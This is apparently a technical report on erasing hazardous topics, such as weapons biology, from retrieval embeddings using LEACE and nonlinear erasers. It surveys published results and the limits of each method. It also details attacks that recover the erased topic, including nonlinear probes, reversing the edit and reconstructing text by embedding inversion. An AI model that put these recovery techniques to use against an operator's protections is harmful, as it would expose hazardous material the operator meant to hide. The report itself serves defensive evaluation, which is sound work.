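The condition leaves many possible maps, and whitening identifies the best one. Each number in the erased embedding has to come from the part of the original that is uncorrelated with the label. The closest replacement for a number is therefore the best linear prediction of it from that part. Whitening multiplies the centred embeddings by W = Σ^(−1/2), so that every direction has a variance of 1 and different directions are uncorrelated. In these coordinates "uncorrelated" and "perpendicular" mean the same thing, so an ordinary orthogonal projection finds all of these best predictions at once. LEACE has three steps:

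1. Whiten the embedding, giving W(x − μ).
2. Remove the component along Wδ, the whitened difference of means.
3. Multiply by W⁻¹ to undo the whitening, and add μ back.

In one formula, with Q as the orthogonal projection onto the line through Wδ,

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

For a two-way label this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Like mean projection, LEACE moves each text's embedding along δ. Mean projection sets the distance using the embedding's component along δ, while LEACE uses a score with weights Σ⁻¹δ, which are, up to scale, the weights of a least-squares probe for the label.

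In the example, whitening moves the class means to about (0.65, −0.27) and (−0.65, 0.27). A text at (2, 1) whitens to about (1.04, 0.65). Removing the component along the line between the class means leaves about (0.38, 0.92), and undoing the whitening gives (1, 1). The formula gives the same result for any text:

- Σ⁻¹ is [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]], so with δ = (2, 0) the top of the fraction is x₁ − x₂ and the bottom is 2.
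- LEACE therefore subtracts (x₁ − x₂, 0), which sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂).
- The class means (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both land on (0, 0).
- The average squared change is the variance of x₁ − x₂, which is 3 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 2.

| Method | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Class means equal? | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection, or ideal R-LACE | (0, x₂) | Yes | 3 |
| INLP, one round | both numbers become (x₁ + x₂)/2 | No | 1 |
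| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | Yes | 4 |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | Yes | 2 |

Deleting x₁ also discards information unrelated to the label. LEACE instead replaces x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂, which has zero covariance with the label because x₂ does.

This is also why the projection is oblique. The theorem determines which direction must be removed, but not where the points should land. Mean projection moves every point along δ to the line x₁ = 0, which is perpendicular to δ. LEACE moves them along δ to the line x₁ = x₂, which follows the tilt of the data, so most points move less. The two methods agree only when δ lies along one of the data's principal axes, the eigenvectors of Σ.

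Belrose and colleagues tested how much this matters by erasing part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) at every layer of several language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, an orthogonal method that is the same as mean projection when the label has only two values. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Only the comparison between the two methods is likely to carry over to retrieval, because editing every layer is much harsher than editing a finished embedding once, and language models depend on grammar more than a retriever depends on any one topic.

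In another test, with 18 part-of-speech labels, LEACE removed 17 directions. INLP removed 360 and still hadn't reached guardedness.

LEACE also needs little compute and storage. Fitting it takes one pass through the labelled embeddings to compute means and covariances, plus some matrix algebra. For a single topic, the operator then stores only three vectors, and can erase the topic from a new document or query embedding without knowing its label.

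An oblique projection can lengthen vectors. In the example, (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). In some models, erasing at every layer made the vectors grow until the calculation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with SAL. The blend still guards, because any weighted average of two guarding matrices is also a guarding matrix.

An operator who knows every text's label can make an even smaller change. Oracle LEACE, which EleutherAI also describes on its blog, shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. In the example, it subtracts (1, 0) from hazardous texts and (−1, 0) from harmless ones, for an average squared change of 1. A search company can't use this for incoming queries because it doesn't know their labels. For a two-way label, LEACE's average squared change is the oracle's divided by the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on the embeddings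 explains. That share is one half here, so LEACE's average squared change is 2.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only linear models. In the GloVe tests, a small neural network still identified gender with 81.6 percent accuracy after mean projection and 85.0 percent after INLP. Stacking linear models can also break the guarantee. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with two output classes can't recover an erased two-way label, but one with more classes sometimes can, through the pattern of its outputs. A librarian who trains a classifier to sort erased embeddings into 50 subjects could therefore reveal which documents are hazardous by publishing its predictions.

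For a fixed query, the dot product is a linear function of the document embedding, so after erasure hazardous and harmless documents have the same average score. But search returns the highest-scoring documents, and these can still include hazardous ones.

The guarantee also covers only the label the operator supplied, and only across the whole collection on which it was balanced. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in *Null It Out* that gender might be unreadable across a whole set of biographies but still readable among those of nurses.

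The same can happen with hazardous virology. Suppose an embedding has one number for virology and one for danger. Hazardous papers sit at (1, 1), vaccine papers at (1, 0) and tax law at (0, 0), and the harmless texts are half vaccine papers and half tax law. The harmless mean is (0.5, 0), so δ is (0.5, 1). Removing that direction leaves one number, the virology value minus half the danger value. This is 0 for tax law, 0.5 for hazardous papers and 1 for vaccine papers. The harmless texts average 0.5, the same as the hazardous ones, so the embedding is linearly guarded. But within the virology papers alone, a threshold still separates the hazardous papers from the vaccine papers.

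He and colleagues proved that when two yes-or-no labels are associated, erasure can't hide one of them both across the whole collection and within each group defined by the other, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the other label. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image encoders. In all four, the erased attribute remained readable within groups.

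Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each group but gives up the guarantee for the whole collection. Applied to a library's embeddings, it would leave the topic of virology detectable but hide from linear probes which virology papers are hazardous. That may be closer to what an institute publishing its embeddings needs. Nobody appears to have tried it on hazardous text, and the operator would need labels for both the general subject and the hazard.

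The guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the map. The class means in that sample differ slightly from those across all the texts the system will process, so a probe may do slightly better than chance on new documents. He and colleagues show that when the topic is strongly encoded, the squared gap remaining between the class means, measured in whitened coordinates, grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the length of the embedding and n is the number of labelled texts. A 4,096-dimensional embedding therefore needs more than five times as many labelled texts as a 768-dimensional one to reach the same ratio.

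The problem is worse when there are fewer labelled texts than dimensions in the embedding. The regression that LEACE uses to calculate how far to move each text can then overfit, as a probe can. With 600 expert-labelled papers, for example, the guarantee would hold perfectly for those papers but poorly for other texts.

### Erasing several topics at once

An operator can erase biological, chemical and cyber threats together by using a single label with four values, one for each threat and one for everything else, if every document belongs to exactly one class. LEACE then makes the four class means equal. The differences between four means span at most three directions, so LEACE removes at most three of the embedding's 4,096 dimensions.

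A document can belong to more than one topic. For example, a paper on a toxin can count as both biological and chemical. To handle this, the operator can give each topic its own yes-or-no column. LEACE accepts any number of columns and removes at most one direction for each. This guards each topic separately but not combinations of topics, so a linear probe might still pick out documents that are both biological and chemical. Guarding the combinations too requires a separate class for each one. Three overlapping topics make eight classes, and LEACE would remove up to seven directions. Some classes would contain very few documents, so their means would be unreliable.

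Fitting the topics one at a time also works if the operator fits the second map on embeddings from which the first topic has already been erased. A linear map can't create covariance where there was none, so the first topic stays hidden. If the operator fits both maps on the original embeddings and applies them in sequence, the first map can shift the direction that the second was meant to remove, and the second topic may remain readable. Fitting all the topics together avoids this problem and gives the smallest total change.

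### Renormalising the vectors

Most retrievers use embeddings of length 1, and LEACE changes their lengths. To keep ranking by cosine, an operator has to divide each erased vector by its new length. This step isn't linear, since the divisor differs from text to text, and it can break the guarantee.

Suppose that after erasure two hazardous texts have embeddings (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), and two harmless texts both have the embedding (0.6, 0.6). Both classes average (0.6, 0.6), so the label is linearly guarded. Dividing each embedding by its length moves the hazardous texts to about (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), and the harmless ones to about (0.71, 0.71). A linear probe that adds the two coordinates now separates the classes perfectly, because the sum is about 1.26 for each hazardous text and 1.41 for each harmless one.

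Leaving the vectors unnormalised keeps the formal guarantee but doesn't hide this information from someone who has them. That person can divide each vector by its length and then train a linear probe, which amounts to using a nonlinear probe on the stored vectors. Skipping normalisation also affects search, because longer vectors get larger dot products and ranking by dot product no longer matches ranking by distance.

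The operator could refit LEACE on the renormalised vectors, which would equalise the class means again but also make the lengths unequal again. Whichever version the operator releases, the test should use exactly the vectors that other people will receive.

The guarantee still holds if the operator rotates the vectors after erasure or keeps only their first 128 numbers, because both operations are linear. Rounding the vectors to short binary codes isn't linear, so the operator has to train new probes on the codes.

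## Can the topic be recovered after linear erasure?

The topic can usually be recovered after linear erasure. In published tests on text, small neural networks could often still predict the erased label after LEACE, in some cases almost as accurately as before. Even a linear probe can recover some of the label information from texts outside the sample used to fit the eraser. An attacker who can run the encoder may not need a probe, because they can often reconstruct a short text from its vector. None of the leakage tests below used a retrieval encoder or a hazardous topic. The closest label to a hazardous topic is whether a chatbot's response was safe.

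### Equal means, unequal spread

LEACE makes the average embeddings of the two classes equal, but the classes can still differ in every other way. Suppose that after erasure, one number x in the embedding follows a bell curve centred on 0 for both classes. Its standard deviation is 1 for hazardous texts and 3 for harmless ones, and the two classes are equally common.

For a linear probe trained in the usual way, the best weight on x is zero, so the probe gives every text a 50 percent chance of being hazardous. Ranking the texts by x gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, though, and a cut-off set by hand does a little better than chance. Labelling texts with x above 1.57 harmless and the rest hazardous is correct for 94 percent of hazardous texts and 30 percent of harmless ones, or 62 percent overall.

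Distance from zero is much more informative. If the attacker calls a text hazardous whenever x is between −1.57 and 1.57, the rule is right for 88 percent of hazardous texts and 60 percent of harmless ones, or 74 percent overall. The value 1.57 is where the two bell curves cross, which is the solution of

exp(−t²/2) = exp(−t²/18) / 3, or t² = (9/4) ln 3

A linear probe can't express this rule because the rule needs a cut-off on each side of zero. A neural network can express it with two hidden units, one computing max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x), since their sum is the distance from zero. Small advantages from individual numbers also add up across an embedding. With ten independent numbers like x, a cut-off on the sum of their squares would be right about 99 percent of the time.

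Hazardous documents cover one narrow subject and harmless ones cover everything else, so the hazardous documents are likely to form a compact cluster while the harmless ones scatter widely. LEACE moves the centre of the hazardous cluster to the centre of the harmless documents, but the cluster stays compact.

Equal means are therefore a much weaker condition than complete removal. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the embedding and the label, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could predict the label from the embedding better than chance.

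### What nonlinear probes recover

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to three sets of embeddings and then trained a small neural network to predict the erased label. The network was scikit-learn's standard multilayer classifier, trained for at most 20 passes through the training data. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Embeddings | Erased label | Before | After LEACE | Guessing |
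|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 300 numbers (DeepMoji) | African-American or Standard American English | 88.0 | 84.5 | 50.0 |
| Biographies, 768 numbers (BERT) | Gender | 99.4 | 98.6 | 53.5 |
| Single words, 300 numbers (GloVe) | Male or female association | 100.0 | 96.3 | 50.0 |

LEACE removed about 9 percent of the probe's advantage over guessing on the tweets and less than 2 percent on the biographies. It also did almost no harm, as accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 80.0 to 79.8 percent. Both results make sense because LEACE removes one direction out of hundreds.

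LEACE did make the label harder to learn. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured this by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the embeddings and trains a probe on the labels received so far. The length is shorter when the probe needs fewer examples to learn the label. For gender in the biographies, it rose from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits. An attacker with only a few labelled vectors might therefore do worse than the results in the table.

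In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) ran a broader test on the internal states of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased labels for gender in biographies, the safety of chatbot responses, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They fitted each eraser on 7,200 examples, trained a new network with 128 hidden units on the erased vectors, and scored it on 2,400 further examples.

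| Erased label | Probe accuracy after LEACE, average of 13 models | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.3 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 73.2 | 51.0 |
| Sycophancy | 69.3 | 56.0 |

The probe's accuracy after erasure varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For safety, it ranged from 58.9 percent on Gemma 3 12B to 83.7 percent on Llama 3.2 3B. For sycophancy, LEACE reduced the probe to guessing on all three Qwen models, but the probe still reached 92.0 percent on Mistral 7B. An operator therefore has to measure the leakage for each label on the encoder in use rather than rely on published results from other models.

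INLP wasn't much better than LEACE. Averaged over all 39 combinations of model and label, the probe scored about 19 percentage points above the baseline after LEACE and 14 to 16 points above it after INLP. Both papers also test methods built to resist nonlinear probes, which leave much less for such probes to recover.

Avitan and colleagues name unequal spread as one cause of the leakage, and one of their experiments supports this. After applying LEACE, they also removed the two directions along which the spreads of the two classes differed most. The probe's average accuracy on the safety label fell from 73.2 to 62.5 percent, so these directions accounted for roughly half of the leakage on that label. For gender, average accuracy fell only from 74.3 to 68.7 percent.

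The biographies in the two studies come from the same collection, but the probe scored 98.6 percent in one study and 74.3 percent in the other. The studies used different encoders and probes, and the higher-scoring probe was trained on roughly 260,000 biographies, compared with 7,200 examples for the other. The difference in training data probably explains part of the gap. If so, an attacker with thousands of labelled documents on a hazardous topic would recover less than one with hundreds of thousands, and few attackers would have that many.

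### Texts outside the fitting sample

LEACE's guarantee is exact only on the texts used to fit it. Because of sampling error, a linear probe can still recover part of the label from new texts.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the true class means are 3 standard deviations apart along one direction, and all the other numbers in the embedding are independent noise with the same spread. Before erasure, the best linear probe is right 93 percent of the time. The operator estimates the difference of means from n labelled texts, half of them hazardous. Each number in the estimate has an error with a variance of 4/n, and over d numbers the squared errors add up to about r = 4d/n. The estimated direction is therefore tilted away from the true one, and removing it leaves a squared gap between the class means of about

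9r / (9 + r)

The table shows how well the best linear probe would then do on new texts.

| Numbers per embedding | Labelled texts | Accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 400 | 85% |
| 768 | 20,000 | 58% |
| 4,096 | 400 | 91% |
| 4,096 | 20,000 | 67% |

When embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, erasure fitted on 400 labelled texts does almost nothing on new texts, even though a probe trained on the same 400 texts would find no signal. This result assumes an attacker with unlimited labelled vectors. It is the same for mean projection and LEACE, because both remove the same estimated direction.

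Samples of a few hundred texts are realistic, because nobody has millions of expert-labelled passages on weapons biology. Duan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *C²U in RAG*, fitted LEACE and INLP on 400 labelled examples for each of four retrieval encoders, whose embeddings have 384 to 1,024 numbers. They measured the effect on search, not leakage, but the first row of the table is close to their situation. By contrast, the language-model tests in *LEACE* used about 4.2 million tokens to fit each eraser and as many again to evaluate it.

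The one direct measurement on text comes from *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a project from the summer of 2023 that used pairs of everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. The project fitted LEACE to the internal states of Llama-2-7b-chat on half of about 13,700 training pairs, then trained linear probes on the erased states. A probe trained on the same half was right about 50 percent of the time, which is chance, but a probe trained on the other half did better. Mean projection gave the same pattern.

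A common check is to score a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE. He and colleagues point out that a fully trained probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data by construction, so the result is no evidence about any other data. A proper test needs three separate samples: one to fit the eraser, one to train the probe and one to score it.

Sampling error probably isn't the main cause of the leakage that Avitan and colleagues found, though it could explain some of it, since they had only 7,200 examples for vectors of up to 5,376 numbers. If it were the main cause, the probe should have scored higher on models with longer vectors. But on the safety label, it scored 68.6 percent on Gemma 3 27B, which has the longest vectors, and 75.2 percent on Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has the shortest, at 896 numbers.

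### Reversing the edit

An attacker who can run the encoder may be able to undo most of the erasure. LEACE moves every embedding along the same direction, the difference of class means δ, and only the distance varies from text to text. If the attacker recognises one document in the index, such as a public paper, they can compute its original embedding and subtract the erased one. The result points along δ, so the attacker learns the erased direction without any labels. They can also work out which topic the operator tried to hide by embedding their own texts and seeing which lie furthest along δ.

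If the original embeddings had length 1 and the operator didn't renormalise them after erasure, the attacker can learn more about the originals. In the earlier two-number example, LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), so a text at (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0.8, 0.8). The attacker knows that the text moved horizontally from a point at distance 1 from the origin, so it must have started at either (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.6, 0.8).

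The same calculation works with vectors of 4,096 numbers. The unknown distance solves a quadratic equation and again has two possible values. The candidates differ in exactly the quantity the operator wanted to hide, so the attacker needs another clue, such as which one is closer to the embeddings of real texts. Renormalising the vectors makes this harder because it discards their lengths. Nobody appears to have tried the attack on a real index.

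### Reconstructing the text

Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its vector. The best-known method, vec2text, dates from 2023 and uses two neural networks. The first generates a guess at the text. The attacker embeds that guess with the encoder that produced the target vector, and the second network compares the two vectors and rewrites the guess. The attacker repeats the embedding and rewriting until the vectors stop getting closer.

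In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for two commercial encoders and an older open one, GTR-base. They tested it on 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, with at most five rounds of rewriting. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered word for word, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
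|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrases of those instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The most vulnerable encoder in this test, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, is also one of the most widely used. Training the attack on it took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which a determined attacker could easily afford.

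Recovery rates for a library of hazardous documents could be higher or lower than these. The 2023 paper that introduced vec2text reported exact recovery of 92 percent of 32-token texts in its strongest setting, so a more thorough search would probably recover more than Elaasar and Lopes did. But an indexed passage is usually far longer than 80 characters, and many of the health-related instructions may have been easy to recover because they followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of". The test also didn't include recent open encoders such as Qwen3 Embedding.

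Exact wording matters less when the attacker only wants the topic. On all the prose, the reconstructions scored above 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to the original. That score doesn't show whether names and numbers are right, which would matter for a laboratory protocol. But it suggests that the gist usually survives, which is normally enough to tell that a document concerns weapons biology.

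There seems to be no published test of inversion on erased vectors. LEACE would probably do little to prevent it. For a single topic, LEACE removes one direction out of 1,536 from a text-embedding-3-small vector, and the rest still encodes the organism, the technique and most of the other content. A linear classifier might no longer be able to recover the operator's label from the vector, but someone reading the reconstructed text could assign it again.

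Some newer attacks seem especially well suited to erased vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which trains a text generator on the attacker's own encoder and then learns a linear map from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. Since LEACE is a linear edit plus a constant shift, the map could compensate for most of it. Another attack, Zero2Text, needs no leaked examples. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's encoder to find which ones fit the target vector. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, every inversion method it compares needs either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their vectors.

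### What each attack needs

All four attacks start from a copy of the erased vectors.

| Attack | What else the attacker needs | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe | Topic labels for some of the erased vectors | Which documents are probably on the topic |
| Linear probe on new texts | Topic labels for some of the erased vectors, and an eraser fitted on too few texts | Which documents are probably on the topic |
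| Reversing the edit | The encoder, one recognisable document, and vectors that nobody has renormalised | Two candidates for each original embedding |
| Inversion | The encoder, or leaked texts with their vectors | The gist of a document, and sometimes its wording |

The main obstacle to training a probe is the need for labels, but they may not be hard to get. In the medical setting that He and colleagues study, the attacker could be a hospital that knows the labels for its own patients and uses them to train a probe for patients elsewhere. Someone with a stolen library index could do the same with any published papers they recognise in it. Inversion needs no topic labels, since the attacker can read the recovered text.

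Each of these attacks defeats the first goal of erasure, which is to hide the topic from someone who holds the vectors. An institute that publishes LEACE-erased embeddings has protected them only against linear probes, and only if it fitted the eraser on enough texts.

Users of a search service don't have the vectors, so they can't run these attacks directly. But if the service shows exact similarity scores, a user who can compute the query embeddings could solve for a document's vector by collecting enough scores for that document, because each score gives one linear equation in the vector's coordinates.

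For a developer who releases an encoder, inversion is irrelevant because the user already has the texts. Nonlinear recovery is a more serious problem, because the user can embed as many labelled documents as they like and train a small network on the embeddings to recover the topic, without changing the encoder's weights.

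## Can erasure hold against nonlinear probes as well?

Erasure can largely hold against nonlinear probes, although nobody can guarantee it for real embeddings. Several newer methods reduce nonlinear probes to near-chance accuracy on labels such as gender and dialect. Most of them remove more useful information than LEACE does, and some would be hard to run in a search system. None of the studies below erased a hazardous topic or measured search results. The closest they came to a hazard label was again the safety of chatbot responses, and only one test used a commercial retrieval encoder.

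### What a nonlinear eraser has to achieve

LEACE leaks because it equalises only the class averages. To defeat every probe, an eraser must equalise the two classes' whole distributions, so that no erased vector is more typical of hazardous texts than of harmless ones. *MUtE* (2026) points out that an eraser can meet this condition by sending every text to the same vector. Every method therefore also needs a rule for preserving other information, and that rule largely determines how much damage the method does.

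### Linear erasure in a kernel space

One approach adds nonlinear features to the embedding and then erases linearly. In the earlier example, a number x averages 0 in both classes but has a standard deviation of 1 for hazardous texts and 3 for harmless ones. If x² is added as a second feature, its average is 1 for hazardous texts and 9 for harmless ones, and a linear eraser can remove this difference in means. A kernel is a formula that gives the dot product of two texts' expanded feature lists without requiring the lists to be written out, so they can be enormous or even infinite.

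Kernel erasure protects only against linear probes of the expanded features. In the same example, LEACE applied to the pair (x, x²) replaces x² with a constant and leaves x unchanged. A linear probe on the result finds nothing, but an attacker can square x to recover the deleted feature.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) found that its method protected gender labels from classifiers that used the same kernel, but not from other nonlinear classifiers.

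### Spreading out each class

FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023) train a neural network to rewrite the embeddings. Both rely on the coding rate, which is roughly the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors to a fixed precision. The rate is higher when the vectors are more spread out. FaRM trains the network to spread the vectors within each class as widely as possible, so that the classes fill the same space.

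KRaM, which *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) introduced, also handles labels that vary continuously, such as a danger score. It maximises

R(Z | K) − λ |R(Z) − b|

where Z is the set of erased embeddings, K records how similar the texts' labels are, b is the coding rate of the original embeddings and λ sets the balance between the two terms. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), the first term pushes apart texts with similar labels, and the second stops the whole set from expanding as a result.

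That formula doesn't require texts that were close together to stay close, and the side effects can be large. Saillenfest and Lemberger rebuilt both methods and tested them on the online biographies. A nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 99.4 percent to 58.8 with FaRM and 56.4 with KRaM, compared with 53.5 for guessing. Accuracy on profession also fell, from 80.0 percent to 55.6 with FaRM and 51.4 with KRaM.

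The damage was much smaller on tweets. Both methods cut accuracy at predicting dialect from 88.0 to 53.7 percent, while accuracy at predicting sentiment fell only from 75.8 to 73.9 percent. Tweets were probably an easier case, because the dataset has equal numbers of each dialect and each sentiment, and its encoder had extra training on sentiment. A hazardous topic is probably more like the biographies, because danger is tied to subject matter much as gender is tied to profession.

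### Matching the classes with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, keeps the eraser linear but uses a nonlinear test to choose it. The eraser is an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions of the embedding and deletes the rest. The number r is the projection's rank. To compare the classes after projection, LEOPARD uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(h, h′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(h, b)

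Here h and h′ are different hazardous texts, b and b′ are different harmless ones, and k is the kernel, a measure of similarity that shrinks from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. If hazardous texts are more similar to each other than to harmless texts, the total is positive. With this kernel, the total is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Gradient descent adjusts a matrix with r columns to reduce this quantity, with a penalty that keeps the columns nearly perpendicular. A final step replaces the result with the nearest true projection. LEOPARD works better when LEACE runs first, because approximately matching the distributions can still leave a small difference in means.

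The table shows what happened on the biographies, whose embeddings have 768 numbers. The scores are the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers, in percent.

| Dimensions kept | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (original) | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| 767 (LEACE alone) | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| 600 | 86.3 | 76.7 |
| 450 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| 350 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
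| Guessing | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Leakage falls steadily as the rank falls, so the operator can choose how many dimensions to delete. But bringing the nonlinear probe's accuracy within three points of chance meant deleting about 600 of the 768. When the encoder has spread information nonlinearly across many directions, a linear eraser has no way to remove it that deletes fewer dimensions.

### Minimising dependence directly

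Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, dropped the restriction to projections. Their method, Obliviator, trains networks to minimise the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which they estimate from n texts as

HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n²

K holds the similarity of every pair of embeddings, L holds the similarity of every pair of labels, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when texts with similar embeddings tend to share a label. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if the embedding and the label are independent.

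Obliviator works in rounds of two steps:

1. A small network rewrites the embeddings to lower their dependence on the erased label, while keeping them dependent on the original embeddings and on the previous round's output.
2. An eigenvalue calculation finds functions of the new embeddings that vary most with the information to be kept and have no covariance with the erased label. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

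When Akbari and colleagues tried to do everything with one network in a single round, erasure stalled before it was complete.

They also used stricter tests than earlier studies. For each method, they trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines, which classify a text by its similarity to selected training examples, and reported the highest of the ten scores. In one trial, the neural networks did no better than chance, while a support vector machine still predicted the label with about 80 percent accuracy. After the number of dimensions was reduced, the neural networks were about as accurate as the support vector machine. The label information had still been present in a form that was hard to learn, so one failed probe is weak evidence of erasure.

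Under this test, probes still scored 8 to 14 points above chance after erasure with the best earlier methods. With unmodified encoders, which search operators normally use, the gaps were 8 points for gender in biographies and 9 and 12 points for dialect in two sets of tweets. After erasure with Obliviator, probes scored close to chance on all three.

Obliviator's erasure also removed other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compared methods on the biographies after each had reduced accuracy on gender to about 56 percent, close to guessing. Accuracy on profession was then only about 56 percent with Obliviator, or 61 percent when it could use the profession labels during erasure. The paper's own method kept about 74 percent without those labels.

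Their method is an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the input and a decoder rebuilds it. The encoder turns an embedding x into an erased vector z, and the decoder receives both z and the erased label c. Training minimises

‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

averaged over the texts. Since the decoder gets the label for free, the encoder has no reason to store it in z, but it has to store everything else that the decoder needs to rebuild x. This preserves far more than a general requirement to stay dependent on the original. On 4,096-number embeddings from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, accuracy on profession was still 76.3 percent when accuracy on gender was about 57 percent.

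The research group d_model also reports that AI agents have invented erasure methods that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally small side effects, but its announcement gives no figures.

### Small steps guided by a probe

Avitan and colleagues start from the idea that natural embeddings occupy only a small, curved part of the available space. An edit that leaves this region is likely to damage other information, so their method, MANCE, tries to stay inside it. Each round does the following:

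1. A neural network that predicts the erased label shows which direction of movement would change its prediction fastest.
2. For each embedding, the method finds the nearest unedited embeddings and the main directions in which they vary.
3. It keeps only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those local directions.
4. It moves the embedding that way by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours.

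The method runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight. The variant MANCE++ first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the classes' spreads differ most.

The study covers 119 settings, including the 39 combinations of language model and erased label described earlier. Each of those 39 has a control label that erasure should leave intact, such as profession when gender is erased or helpfulness when safety is erased. The table shows leakage, or how much of the erased label survived, when accuracy on the control label could fall by only a set amount. Leakage is in percentage points above guessing, averaged over the settings that stayed within the limit, and "at chance" means within half a point of guessing.

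| Largest allowed fall in control accuracy | MANCE++ within limit | MANCE++ at chance | MANCE++ leakage | Obliviator leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 33 of 39 | 19 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 3 points | 37 of 39 | 32 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 points | 38 of 39 | 34 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 points | 39 of 39 | 35 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

On the safety label, the two preparatory steps left an average leakage of 11.5 points, and the MANCE rounds cut it to 0.2. The local constraint seems to matter, since a version that took steps of similar size in any direction stayed within the limits in only 20 to 33 settings and still leaked 6 to 10 points in those settings.

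The other 80 settings used photographs of faces. MANCE++ stayed within a one-point limit for 39 of 40 facial attributes when the control attributes were nearly unrelated to the erased one, but for only 19 of 40 when they were closely related. The second case is the better guide to erasing a hazardous topic that is closely related to legitimate ones.

These results are impressive, but probably somewhat optimistic. For each limit, Avitan and colleagues report whichever round had the lowest leakage on the test data. They measure leakage with a neural network, and MANCE edits the embeddings to defeat neural networks. Given what Akbari and colleagues found, a support vector machine might still recover the label. The comparison with Obliviator is also uncertain, because another table in the paper shows it within the limits in only 13 to 19 of the 39 settings. Simai and colleagues did not include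 MANCE in their comparison, so it isn't clear which of the two newest methods is better.

### How much can survive perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* asks what the best possible eraser could preserve. Let X be the original embedding, A the label and Z the erased embedding. The mutual information I(Z; X) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. The entropy H(X | A) is the number of bits of uncertainty about X that remain when the label is known. If Z reveals nothing about the label, then

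I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The proof uses the fact that the eraser's only input is X, so I(Z; X) equals the information that Z contains about X and A together. This is the sum of I(Z; A), which is zero, and I(Z; X | A), which can't exceed H(X | A).

The theory assumes a finite number of possible embeddings and label values, with more embeddings than label values and no embedding that occurs in both classes. Under these assumptions, perfect erasure is always possible, but this is a weak result because mapping every text to the same vector counts as perfect erasure.

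Under these assumptions the embedding determines the label, so the bound allows perfect erasure to remove only as many bits of information as the label contains. That is at most one bit for a yes-or-no label, and about 0.011 bits for a topic that covers one document in a thousand.

The paper gives a way to reach the bound when the two classes match exactly, with the same number of possible embeddings and the same set of probabilities. The eraser then pairs each embedding in one class with an equally likely one in the other and gives both the same output. With a hundred hazardous papers among 100,000 documents, the classes are far from matching. When classes don't match, the method assigns some outputs at random, which still erases the label but generally preserves less.

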